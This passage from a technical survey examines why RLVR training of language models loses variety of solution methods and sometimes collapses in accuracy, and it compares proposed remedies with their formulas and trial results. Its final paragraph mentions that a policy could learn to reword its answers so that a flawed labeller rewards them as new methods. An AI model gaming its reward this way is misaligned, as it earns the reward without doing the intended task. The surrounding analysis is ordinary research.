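Huang and colleagues report that on AIME 2026 all the baseline recipes eventually collapsed, in both model families. The trained Qwen models score well above the untrained ones, so these figures presumably come from before any collapse. The untrained models score 13.7% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of the later improvement there may only be better formatting.

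GPQA-Diamond was an exception to the pattern of rising MEI followed by collapse. Huang and colleagues explain that with four possible answers, a strategy for one question can easily produce the right letter for another. That puts γ close to 1, so Theorem 2 requires almost nothing. The exception fits the theory, but these runs also used different training data, 4,500 science problems instead of maths problems. A cleaner test would be to train on the same maths problems twice, once with open-ended answers and once with four choices.

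MEI can warn of a collapse without showing its cause. It rises whenever the outputs in a group push the model in similar directions, which can happen because methods have disappeared or because the text has become repetitive. In the ModeBench Python runs where all samples for a prompt were identical, MEI would have been at its maximum both in the run that solved every test problem and in the one that solved 17.2%.

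Huang and colleagues also probed the models with prompts and found that distinct methods became harder and harder to elicit. This is more direct evidence that strategies disappear, but a model that has lost its general ability would also fail at any particular method.

### Lost variety without lost accuracy

In ModeBench's Countdown puzzles and several of Longhini and colleagues' robot tasks, policies remained accurate despite a severe loss of variety. Neither study defined modes by their gradients, so their modes may not match strategies as Huang and colleagues define them. Huang and colleagues also expect occasional runs to escape collapse, because Theorem 1 holds only with high probability. One such run therefore doesn't refute them, but it shows that a narrow policy can remain accurate.

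*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* attributes lost variety to updates on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times that increase. For a problem solved one time in eight, pass@256 is already almost 1. More training on this problem cannot noticeably raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the policy on the correct outputs it samples most often.

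In the paper's 20-pass run, the share of training problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. From the fifth pass to the last, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on held-out problems stayed around 72%. On two harder benchmarks, average accuracy barely changed (37.3% to 37.7%), but pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

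An intervention supports this explanation. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered it, and the decline grew with the success rate. However, the paper overstates how much a single success shows. A problem with a true success rate of 1% has about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 92%, so further training on it could help.

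The overtraining explanation predicts that rare solutions disappear slowly while accuracy stays roughly level, so it does not explain a sudden fall. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests where narrowing might hurt accuracy. It argues that RLVR helps when a model's most common output to a prompt is correct, and does harm when the correct output appears less often than another. Small groups of samples often miss such an output, which leaves training with no correct output to reinforce. The paper does not claim to have confirmed its predicted time of collapse on actual checkpoints.

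### Interference between problems

A model could also lose accuracy even if each problem had only one correct method. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) reports that learning to solve some training problems lowers the probability of correct solutions to others. In its analysis, RLVR favours problems the model was already likely to solve and suppresses correct solutions to problems it rarely solved. This competition is between problems, whereas Huang and colleagues' theory describes competition between methods for a single problem.

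Nguyen and colleagues improved pass@k by concentrating training on problems with unlikely solutions. The overtraining paper made a similar change and got a similar result, so these interventions don't show which explanation is right. To test the explanations, one could train on easy problems and measure the success rate on a fixed group of hard ones. Interference predicts that success on some of the hard problems will fall even while the model can still improve on the easy ones. If overtraining is the cause, most of the decline should come after the easy problems are nearly solved.

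Nguyen and colleagues describe a decline in pass@k, not a sudden loss of accuracy. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) shows that coupling between problems can cause a collapse when a model rewards itself without a checker. The same algorithm was safe with few training problems but failed with many. Removing a direction shared by the problems' updates prevented the collapse, and adding it back caused the collapse again.

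That is strong evidence about cause, but it comes from self-rewarded training. When a checker assigns the rewards, wrong answers get none, which should weaken the loop in which a model reinforces its own mistakes. The paper also identifies a protective kind of coupling, so more problems are not always worse even in self-rewarded training. Its forecasts of which runs would collapse were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

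### Running out of entropy

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses the term *entropy collapse* for a large fall in a model's entropy to a very low level. It finds that more severe collapse goes with worse calibration, meaning the model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether it is right. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes the usual explanation, that the model becomes overconfident early and stops exploring.

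According to *PEAR* (2025), Cui and colleagues showed that updates with high probability and high advantage systematically reduce entropy. The softmax example makes the reason clear. If H is the entropy and z_i the logit of output i, then

∂H/∂z_i = −p_i (log p_i + H).

Raising an output's logit lowers the policy's entropy, H, if the output's probability is above exp(−H), and raises the entropy if the probability is below that. With A at 50%, B at 20% and hybrids at 30%, H is 1.03 and exp(−H) is about 36%, so reinforcing A lowers the entropy and reinforcing B raises it. Since the policy samples A more often, entropy tends to fall.

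*LLM-RL Training Stability* (Lu, 2025), a summary of research on these collapses, reports the broader claim that a policy uses up entropy as it improves, which limits how much it can improve. Under GRPO, a policy that always gives the same output gets no gradient, so it should stay where it is. Running out of entropy can therefore explain why a model stops improving, but another mechanism has to explain why it gets worse.

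The theory would be easier to test if experiments separated the entropy of methods from the entropy of phrasing. If the limit comes from lost exploration, restoring variety in methods should raise the limit, but restoring variety in wording alone should not.

### Mismatched software

Reinforcement-learning systems for language models usually sample outputs with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Given the same weights, both programs should assign the same probability to every token, but they add numbers in different orders and round along the way, so their probabilities differ slightly. Even the number of outputs that a program processes together can change the order.

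*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured the difference in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. It was small on average, but for a few tokens the two log-probabilities differed by about 1, so one probability was about 2.7 times the other. Lu reports that mismatch is worst for tokens with very low probability, and that tool use makes such tokens more common because tools return text unfamiliar to the model.

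The training program computes its update as if the outputs came from its own policy, when they came from a slightly different one. Li and Liu (2025) separate two effects of this error. Bias pushes training toward the wrong solution, and variance can make it stall.

Small differences can also compound over a long output. If the ratio of the two programs' probabilities is 1.001 for each of 1,000 tokens, the ratio for the whole output is about 2.7. In practice, differences in opposite directions partly cancel. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), from the Qwen team, describes the usual token-by-token objective as a first-order approximation to the expected reward for whole outputs. In this example, a first-order approximation adds the 1,000 differences and gives a ratio of 2.0 instead of 2.7. The approximation is good only when the differences are small.

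The zero-mismatch study tested whether these errors cause collapse. Its sampling program, VeXact, reproduces the training program's probabilities exactly. The first comparison used a 30-billion-parameter model and REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that makes one update per batch. With an ordinary sampler, the model improved until step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534.

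The study then trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The matched run kept its training reward at around 0.93. In one mismatched run, where the training program recalculated the probabilities of the sampled tokens, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after about step 1,665. In another run, which used the sampling program's probabilities, it fell only to about 0.4. In a check of the first ten steps on school-level maths problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

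This is the best causal evidence about sudden collapse in RLVR, because the matched and mismatched runs had the same tasks and rewards and differed only in the sampler. The matched runs did not collapse, whatever other effects several successful strategies had on them. But the comparison measured rewards, gradients and probabilities without sorting outputs by strategy, so the matched policy may have narrowed to one method without harm, or mismatch may itself destroy variety.

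Less direct evidence supports the same conclusion. Lu reports that training that collapses on one type of graphics processor can become stable at once if the same code resumes from a checkpoint on another type. The weights are the same at that point, so the checkpoint cannot already have lost the strategies it needs. *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) cites earlier work in which running both programs in the same 16-bit number format reduced collapses. The Qwen team found that once training was stable, the same base model consistently reached similar performance in prolonged runs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that collapse is inevitable.

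Mismatch and narrowing could also act together. *Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the size of the mismatch depends on the model's current weights and that smaller updates reduce it. A narrowed policy gives many tokens a probability close to zero, and mismatch is worst for those tokens. Narrowing might then make a numerical collapse more likely, in which case MEI would rise first even though rounding errors caused the collapse. This is a conjecture, but it would reconcile much of the evidence.

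Numerical errors may also have contributed to the collapses in Huang and colleagues' own runs, because they trained with VeRL, the framework used for the comparisons in the zero-mismatch study. But training with Mesh Learning, their proposed remedy, stayed stable in VeRL. This suggests that mismatch alone was not enough to cause a collapse there, unless the remedy also reduced the mismatch.

### Telling the explanations apart

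The explanations predict different courses of training, and each has an observation that would favour it over the others.

| Explanation | Expected course of training | Observation in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Lost strategies | Methods disappear, then accuracy falls suddenly | Collapse also occurs with matched software, and sooner in models with fewer methods |
| Mismatched software | Probability differences and gradients grow, and reward falls | A failing run recovers from the same checkpoint when the software matches |
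| Overtraining | Pass@k falls slowly at large k while accuracy stays level | The decline stops when updates skip problems that the model already solves |
| Interference between problems | Some problems improve as others get worse | Problems with only one correct method also get worse |
| Entropy exhaustion | Accuracy levels off as entropy runs out | Restoring varied methods raises the plateau |

One experiment could test both lost strategies and mismatch. It would start with two equally accurate versions of a model, one that uses methods A and B and one that uses only A. Researchers would train each version with an ordinary sampler and with a matched one, over several random seeds, and sort the outputs by method at every checkpoint. If lost strategies cause the collapse, the version with only A should fail early with either sampler. If mismatch is the cause, both versions should fail with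 the ordinary sampler and remain stable with the matched one. If both fail only with the ordinary sampler, but the version with only A fails sooner, then losing strategies makes a model more vulnerable to numerical error but cannot cause the collapse alone.

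## Trials of remedies and what they show about causes

Trying a remedy can test a suspected cause. If training loses rare methods because its samples miss them, bringing those methods back should preserve variety. If losing variety destroys accuracy, preserving variety should prevent collapse. But a remedy can work for a reason its designers didn't expect, so the most informative trials include controls that leave out one part of the remedy at a time.

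Unless noted otherwise, the team that proposed a remedy also ran its trials and decided how carefully to tune the alternatives.

### Paying more for rare answers

Inverse probability scaling, the remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose, divides each output's reward by how common its outcome is in the group:

new reward = r / max(f, ε).

Here f is the outcome's share of the group, and ε is a floor that keeps very rare outcomes from getting very large rewards. The rest of GRPO is unchanged.

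In the earlier group of ten, which had five outputs of method A, two of B and three hybrids, each A output now receives a reward of 1/0.5 = 2 and each B output 1/0.2 = 5. The group's mean reward is 2, so each A output has an advantage of zero, each B output about +1.73 and each hybrid about −1.15. Under ordinary GRPO, A's total advantage was 2.5 times B's.

With exact frequencies, outcome i's logit changes at the rate

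r_i − p_i Σ r_k,

which is the gradient of Σ r_i log p_i. This is the update for imitating a fixed dataset in which each outcome appears in proportion to its reward, so it minimises a forward KL divergence. A and B end at half each from any starting policy that uses both, and their shares cannot cycle. In this simple model, several targets are no obstacle to convergence once the size of an update stops depending on how often the policy already samples each one.

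Producing answers in proportion to their reward is less attractive when wrong answers also earn some reward. Suppose two right answers earn 1 each, and twenty different wrong answers earn 0.1 each for good formatting. Ignoring the floor, the wrong answers would make up half of all outputs, whereas ordinary reward maximisation would eliminate them.

Sinha and colleagues first tested inverse scaling on a grid with several equally good regions. In two dimensions, with four such regions, GRPO and FlowRL, another method that aims at a distribution over rewarded outcomes, both settled mostly on one region, even with an entropy bonus. Inverse scaling covered all four and reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, with sixteen regions, the distance fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

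They then fine-tuned language models on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which each problem has a known, finite set of acceptable answers. All three methods used the same rewards and number of samples. The table gives the share of acceptable answers that the trained model found, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some data | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
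| 3D block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit observed traits | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These gains depend on the group size. With only four samples per group, the model found 17.6% of the causal graphs with inverse scaling, barely more than the 16.0% with GRPO. This is as expected, because the rule cannot reward an outcome that is missing from the group. The results are less regular than the clear trade-off that Sinha and colleagues describe between accurate frequencies and stable updates. With a floor of 0.2, the model found 43.9% at 16 samples, 25.6% at 32 and 42.2% at 64. With eight samples, raising the floor from 0.1 to 0.2 weakened the correction but increased the share of graphs found from 27.5% to 42.0%.

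In a drug-discovery test, inverse scaling replaced the learning rule in REINVENT, an established method for generating molecules. The number of different molecules that scored above 0.85 on one task rose from 418 to 1,580. The published comparison doesn't include plain GRPO, so the change of algorithm may account for some of the gain.

The rule preserves variety only between outcomes that have been labelled as different. In the earlier grid experiment with two endpoints, the policy still narrowed to a few paths to each endpoint. On the digit-7 question, labelling by final answer would treat A and B as the same outcome, so the rule would not protect B.

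d'Aliberti and colleagues tested several related rules on ModeBench. They had a competing method and did not tune the others for the benchmark. GAPO, which weights correct outputs by how often their mode appears in the group, raised PCMD by 0.65 on the ingredient-planning task and 0.34 on the arithmetic puzzles. Its average gain over five domains was 0.225. SetPO, which rewards an output for what it adds to the meaning of the whole group, gained 0.066.

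Uniform-correct policy optimisation (UCPO), by Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), redistributes advantage among the correct outputs in a group so that training favours them more evenly. In the ModeBench trial it raised average PCMD by at most 0.02. UCPO cannot shift advantage to B when every correct output in a group uses A, and the ordinary training runs on ModeBench soon reached that state. The trial is therefore better evidence of what happens after a method has disappeared from the samples than of how well UCPO preserves methods that are still common.

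Differential smoothing, the remedy that Gai and colleagues derived from their analysis of selection bias, applies its correction for diversity to correct outputs only. A simple version shows why that restriction matters. Add a bonus of −γ log q_i to the reward of each correct output, where q_i is its starting probability. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the ratio of A to B at the optimum becomes

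(q_A/q_B)^(1 − γ/β).

If A starts 1.5 times as common as B, setting the bonus's γ to half of β reduces the ratio to 1.22, and setting it equal to β makes the two equally common. Giving failures the same bonus would also encourage rare mistakes. Like the other changes to the reward, this one works only if B appears in the samples.

### Anchors and averages

A KL penalty toward the starting policy is an older remedy. D'Aliberti and colleagues added it to Dr. GRPO at six strengths from 0.001 to 0.3, keeping the number of samples and updates the same. The strongest penalty had opposite effects in two domains.

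| Domain and method | PCMD | Problems solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredient planning, KL penalty of 0.3 | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| Ingredient planning, replay of stored solutions | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| Equation solving, KL penalty of 0.3 | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| Equation solving, replay of stored solutions | 0.039 | 81.6% |

The starting model already had a PCMD of 0.91 on ingredient planning, so staying close to it preserved a lot of variety. On equation solving, staying close to the starting model mostly preserved its failure to solve the problems. This agrees with the formula for the KL-penalised optimum.

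Changing the divergence doesn't remove this dependence on the reference. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposed forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties to better preserve diversity. But the Jensen–Shannon version was one of the baselines that collapsed in Huang and colleagues' experiments, and forward KL fell short in the study of plasticity-preserving penalties. Reverse KL is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause.

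*Beyond Mode Collapse* does blame reverse KL, and its remedy, distribution matching, approximates forward KL within each group. For every output in the group, the method computes two shares:

target share ∝ exp(reward/α)

policy share ∝ exp(average log-probability per token).

It then adds the mean squared difference between the two lists to the GRPO loss. The squared error keeps gradients bounded, whereas a true forward KL could produce very large gradients when the policy assigns almost no probability to an output.

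Equal rewards produce equal targets for individual texts, but not necessarily equal shares for methods. If method A can be worded in 16 ways and method B in only one, and all 17 texts are equally probable, A gets 94% of the total probability. Averaging log-probability per token also allows equally rewarded texts to differ in probability. Two such texts of 100 and 200 tokens can both match their targets perfectly with an average log-probability of −0.1 per token, but the longer one is then about 22,000 times less probable. The paper's claim that a perfect match makes the policy sample in proportion to exp(reward/α) does not account for this effect of length.

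The main trial used hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. Distribution matching raised the average quality of solutions from 40.1% to 43.9% on problems in text and from 38.4% to 43.1% on problems with images. Accuracy on mathematical reasoning improved by 2.0%. The better solutions are consistent with the policy exploring for longer, but solution quality is only indirect evidence of variety.

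Weight averaging works without changing the training at all. It recovered most of the lost pass@k in Dang and colleagues' small models. With equal weights, the average of an early and a late checkpoint is

θ = ½ θ_early + ½ θ_late.

Averaging the checkpoints restored much of the lost coverage without undoing all of the gain in accuracy, so the two effects must be at least partly separable. The method requires two checkpoints close enough for their average to work as a model, and the earlier one must still have the solutions that the later one lost.

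### Replaying one example of each solution

The replay method that d'Aliberti and colleagues propose stores one correct example of each mode that the model finds for a problem, up to 16. Training then returns to these examples whether or not the current policy still produces them. For a problem with k stored examples, the extra loss is

−(1/k) Σ log π(e_c | x) / |e_c|,

where e_c is the stored example for mode c and |e_c| is its length in tokens. Adding this to MaxRL gives Re:Max, and adding it to Dr. GRPO gives Re:Dr.

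In the simple softmax model, replay changes the logit of a stored mode at the rate λ(1/k − p), where λ is the weight on the replay loss, k is the number of stored modes, and p is the probability that the policy uses that mode. Suppose the policy fails 1% of the time and uses B 1% of the time. The ordinary policy gradient changes B's logit at a rate of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, while replay of A and B changes it at a rate of 0.49λ. Once the policy stops failing, the only equilibrium is an even split between A and B. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that no stored mode can vanish in this model if the set of stored examples stays fixed.

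Replay and control runs used the same starting weights, problems, number of updates and number of new samples. The control also ran the replay code, but with the replay gradient set to zero. The table shows the smallest model's results, averaged over five domains.

| Training | PCMD | Problems solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 0.004 | 44.4% |
| Dr. GRPO with 24 samples per update instead of 16 | 0.008 | 43.5% |
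| Replay of past successes as often as they occurred | 0.133 | 58.3% |
| Replay of the first success only | 0.218 | 70.7% |
| Replay of one example per mode (Re:Dr) | 0.372 | 74.8% or 79.6% |

(The paper gives both percentages for Re:Dr in different comparisons.)

Larger groups made almost no difference. Once a mode has nearly disappeared, a group of 24 samples is almost as likely to miss it as a group of 16. Replaying stored examples avoids this problem because training no longer has to rediscover the mode, which supports the idea that lost modes don't return because they are no longer sampled. Tuning the control for accuracy did not close the gap with replay either. On the two domains where d'Aliberti and colleagues compared them, the tuned control's PCMD stayed below 0.1.

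More surprisingly, storing only one success per problem as a replay target still provided 58% of the gain in PCMD. One possible reason is that the first success usually comes from an early policy that is still varied. The stored solutions to 384 problems might then preserve some of that variety and act partly as an anchor.

A closer test of equal weighting compared it with a version that kept the stored examples but replayed each mode in proportion to how often it appeared in new samples. In eight attempts per problem, equal weighting produced 0.32 more correct modes beyond the first. The share of problems solved differed by one percentage point, with an interval from −12 to +14. Equal weighting therefore seems to add variety, but its effect on accuracy remains uncertain.

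The full replay method also gives evidence on whether several targets destabilise training. It gave the model more targets per problem than the single-example version and weighted them equally, yet accuracy was higher. Across three model sizes, Re:Dr had a higher average PCMD than Dr. GRPO in all 14 measurable comparisons, and Re:Max had a higher average than MaxRL in 14 of 15.

The accuracy collapse on equation solving described earlier occurred in the runs with a 7-billion-parameter model. In the next table, both runs in each pair used the same problems and random seed.

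| Domain | Solved: MaxRL | Solved: Re:Max | PCMD: MaxRL | PCMD: Re:Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 63.1% | 80.5% | 0.001 | 0.138 |
| Graph colouring | 39.6% | 81.8% | 0.055 | 0.353 |
| Equation solving | 0.0% | 74.4% | undefined | 0.017 |
| Ingredient planning | 76.0% | 77.9% | 0.384 | 0.348 |

On equation solving, Re:Max improved at every evaluation through update 1,344 and then stayed within one percentage point of its best result so far. Its final PCMD was only 0.017, so replay prevented the collapse even though the correct solutions had almost no variety. Narrowness alone therefore cannot have caused the collapse. Replay probably helped because stored successes provided a learning signal when the new samples contained none. This is one pair of runs, and ModeBench's labels may not match strategies as Huang and colleagues define them, but the result counts against the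 idea that having few distinct solutions necessarily leads to low accuracy.

Replay also helped when the checker could not distinguish methods. On six sets of maths problems, the checker tested only the final answer, so training could store just one example per problem. On all six sets, models trained with Re:Dr still solved more problems within 32 attempts than models trained with Dr. GRPO. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the share solved was 87.5% before training, 76.7% after Dr. GRPO and 85.0% after Re:Dr. Adding replay to MaxRL changed little, perhaps because MaxRL already gives more weight to successes on problems that the model rarely solves.

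Replay helped much less on 21 programming problems written by people outside the project, raising the share of correct training samples by 1.4 percentage points over 128 updates. The improvement appeared in nine of ten matched pairs, but it was in accuracy during training and doesn't show that the model learned more methods.

### Holding back the fastest-growing method

In Mesh Learning, by Huang and colleagues, a second language model writes four short descriptions of possible methods for each training problem. The model being trained then produces a separate group of outputs for each description. A balancing term keeps the methods from growing at different rates.

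For method i, let z_i be the average log-probability of its correct outputs and z_i,ref the same average under the original model. The penalty is

KL(uniform ‖ softmax(z − z_ref)).

Suppose the average log-probability has risen by 2 for A and by 1 for B. The softmax gives 0.73 and 0.27, so the penalty pushes A down and B up with a strength of 0.23 each. If both had risen by the same amount, the penalty would have no effect. Because the penalty compares growth since the start of training, it tends to preserve the original balance between methods instead of making them equally common.

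Huang and colleagues kept the training data, the number of samples and most settings the same as for the baselines. Mesh Learning had the highest score in all eight combinations of two Qwen models and four benchmarks. It beat the best baseline by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points with the 7-billion-parameter model and by 2.1 to 13.4 points with the 4-billion-parameter model. The largest gain was on AIME 2026, from 43.3% to 56.7%, or from 52 to 68 correct attempts out of 120 (four at each of 30 problems).

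Better strategy descriptions don't explain the improvement. When Huang and colleagues added the descriptions to five other training recipes, none of which used the balancing term, most scores fell or barely changed. The largest gain was 5.5 points. The largest loss was 14.1 points, when GRPO with a Jensen–Shannon penalty fell from 44.8% to 30.7% on GPQA-Diamond. Seeing several methods during training was evidently not enough for the model to benefit from them.

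The main comparison has no run with the balancing term alone, so it can't show whether balancing would work without the descriptions. The size of the balancing effect is also puzzling, because the balancing penalty has a weight of only 10⁻⁵. In the paper's objectives as written, a typical output in a group of 16 gets a weight of about 1/16 from the reward term and less than 10⁻⁵ from the balancing term. Training software often averages the reward term over tokens, which would narrow the gap. The balancing term would also matter more in groups where every output is correct, because the reward term is zero there.

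The benefit persisted with many attempts per problem. On AIME 2026, the smaller model's pass@128 was 32.6 points higher with Mesh Learning than with the baselines. This fits with the model having retained more useful approaches. It doesn't show that losing such approaches causes accuracy collapse, since the balancing term could have stabilised training in some other way.

### Giving each method its own label

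A policy can use only behaviour A when given one label and only behaviour B when given another. Each label then has a single target, and a user who wants variety can supply both labels. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a language model this way, using a method called MODA. The labels are instructions such as "You are role 1", which don't describe how the role should behave.

For each prompt, six roles produce one output each. The reward for an output is

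λ_q × quality + λ_d × gate × distance + penalties.

A reward model scores quality. The gate is 1 if that score passes a threshold based on five answers from the original model, and 0 otherwise. Distance measures how far an output is in meaning from the nearest other output in the group. The penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and formatting tricks.

Labels would remove the 50% limit in the XOR game of Fu and colleagues, because a shared policy could assign A to role 1 and B to role 2. If both roles earn the same reward for differing, training also has no reason to cycle. (With six roles and separate nearest-neighbour distances, the same guarantee doesn't automatically apply.)

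With explicit reasoning switched off, MODA increased the average distance in meaning between outputs of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 0.164 to 0.419 on four open-ended tasks. Average accuracy on seven general tests, where the model received no role label, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model gave 18 different shades before training and 40 after.

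The gains were uneven. On a task that asks for ideas for future scientific papers, distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176. With explicit reasoning switched on, average distance rose to 0.695, but accuracy on school-level maths problems fell from 90.3% to 83.9%. On NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts, the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

Several ablations separate the parts of the method. Full training produced 77% more distance than adding role labels to the untrained model's prompt, so the labels alone do not explain the gain. Training with labels but rewarding only quality reduced variety. A version with the same label for every output improved variety less than the full method, as the XOR game would suggest.

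Rewarding only distance gave the most varied outputs, but accuracy was the lowest without labels and collapsed completely with labels. In *Speed is Confidence*, forcing divergence cut accuracy from 86.3% to 48.2%. A reward for being different can favour a hybrid over a second copy of A, so a condition like MODA's quality gate is important.

Longhini and colleagues use hidden labels to preserve different robot behaviours. A steering policy receives a label z and chooses the random noise that the original robot policy turns into actions. A classifier, q, tries to infer the label from the states that the robot visits. The reward is

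task reward + λ [log q(z | state) − log p(z)].

With two equally common labels, the bonus is log 2, or about 0.69, when the classifier is certain and correct, and zero when it can only guess. The robot therefore earns more if label 1 reliably leads it left past an obstacle and label 2 reliably leads it right. It could also earn the bonus with a trivial difference, such as two slightly different paths on the same side.

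Training first uses the bonus alone and adds the task reward later. Longhini and colleagues warn that the task reward may otherwise cause collapse before the labels represent different behaviours. They report that the method succeeds more often and preserves more variety than standard fine-tuning. If this two-stage method works, that would suggest that the order in which the rewards are introduced matters as well as the final objective. But the original robot policy stays frozen in the main version, so the labels can only bring out behaviours it already contains.

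An even simpler way to separate the methods is to train on one at a time. Rewarding only A removes the competition by abandoning B. Switching the reward to B later should then shift the shares towards B, just as the shares followed the reward in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment with three cutoff years. Replaying a single stored solution is the closest thing to a controlled trial of one fixed choice per problem. It improved accuracy considerably but preserved less variety than replaying all the solutions found. Labels don't guarantee separation. In the experiment with English and Chinese reasoning, training on one label also changed the model's behaviour on the other, because both shared the same weights.

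### What the remedies cost

Some remedies add little computation but need detailed information about each output, while others need an additional model.

| Remedy | What it needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability scaling | A label for each outcome and enough samples per group | Acts only on outcomes in the current group |
| KL anchor | A copy of the reference model, 1.0 to 6.2 GB in the ModeBench trials | Keeps only what the reference had, including its mistakes |
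| Distribution matching | Rewards and output probabilities | Balances texts, not methods |
| Replay | A label for each solution and under 0.5 MB of storage | Keeps only solutions that the model has found |
| Mesh Learning | Another language model to describe methods before training | Balances only the methods that the descriptions bring out |
| MODA | A reward model, a measure of meaning and five reference answers per prompt | Distance in meaning may not reflect a different method |
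| Robot mode labels | A classifier and an extra stage of training | Finds only behaviours in the original policy |
| Weight averaging | An early checkpoint that is still varied | Cannot restore what that checkpoint lacks |

Replay increased training time by only 2.4% in the smallest model, so computation is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using it. Labels may be harder to obtain. A program can compare two graph colourings exactly, but to distinguish A from B on the digit-7 question it would need to interpret the working. A second language model could do that, but it would require an extra call for each output and would get some labels wrong. If it labelled one reworded A in a group of ten as a new method, inverse scaling with a low floor would give that output a reward of 10, and the policy would learn to reword its answers instead of finding other ways to solve the problem.
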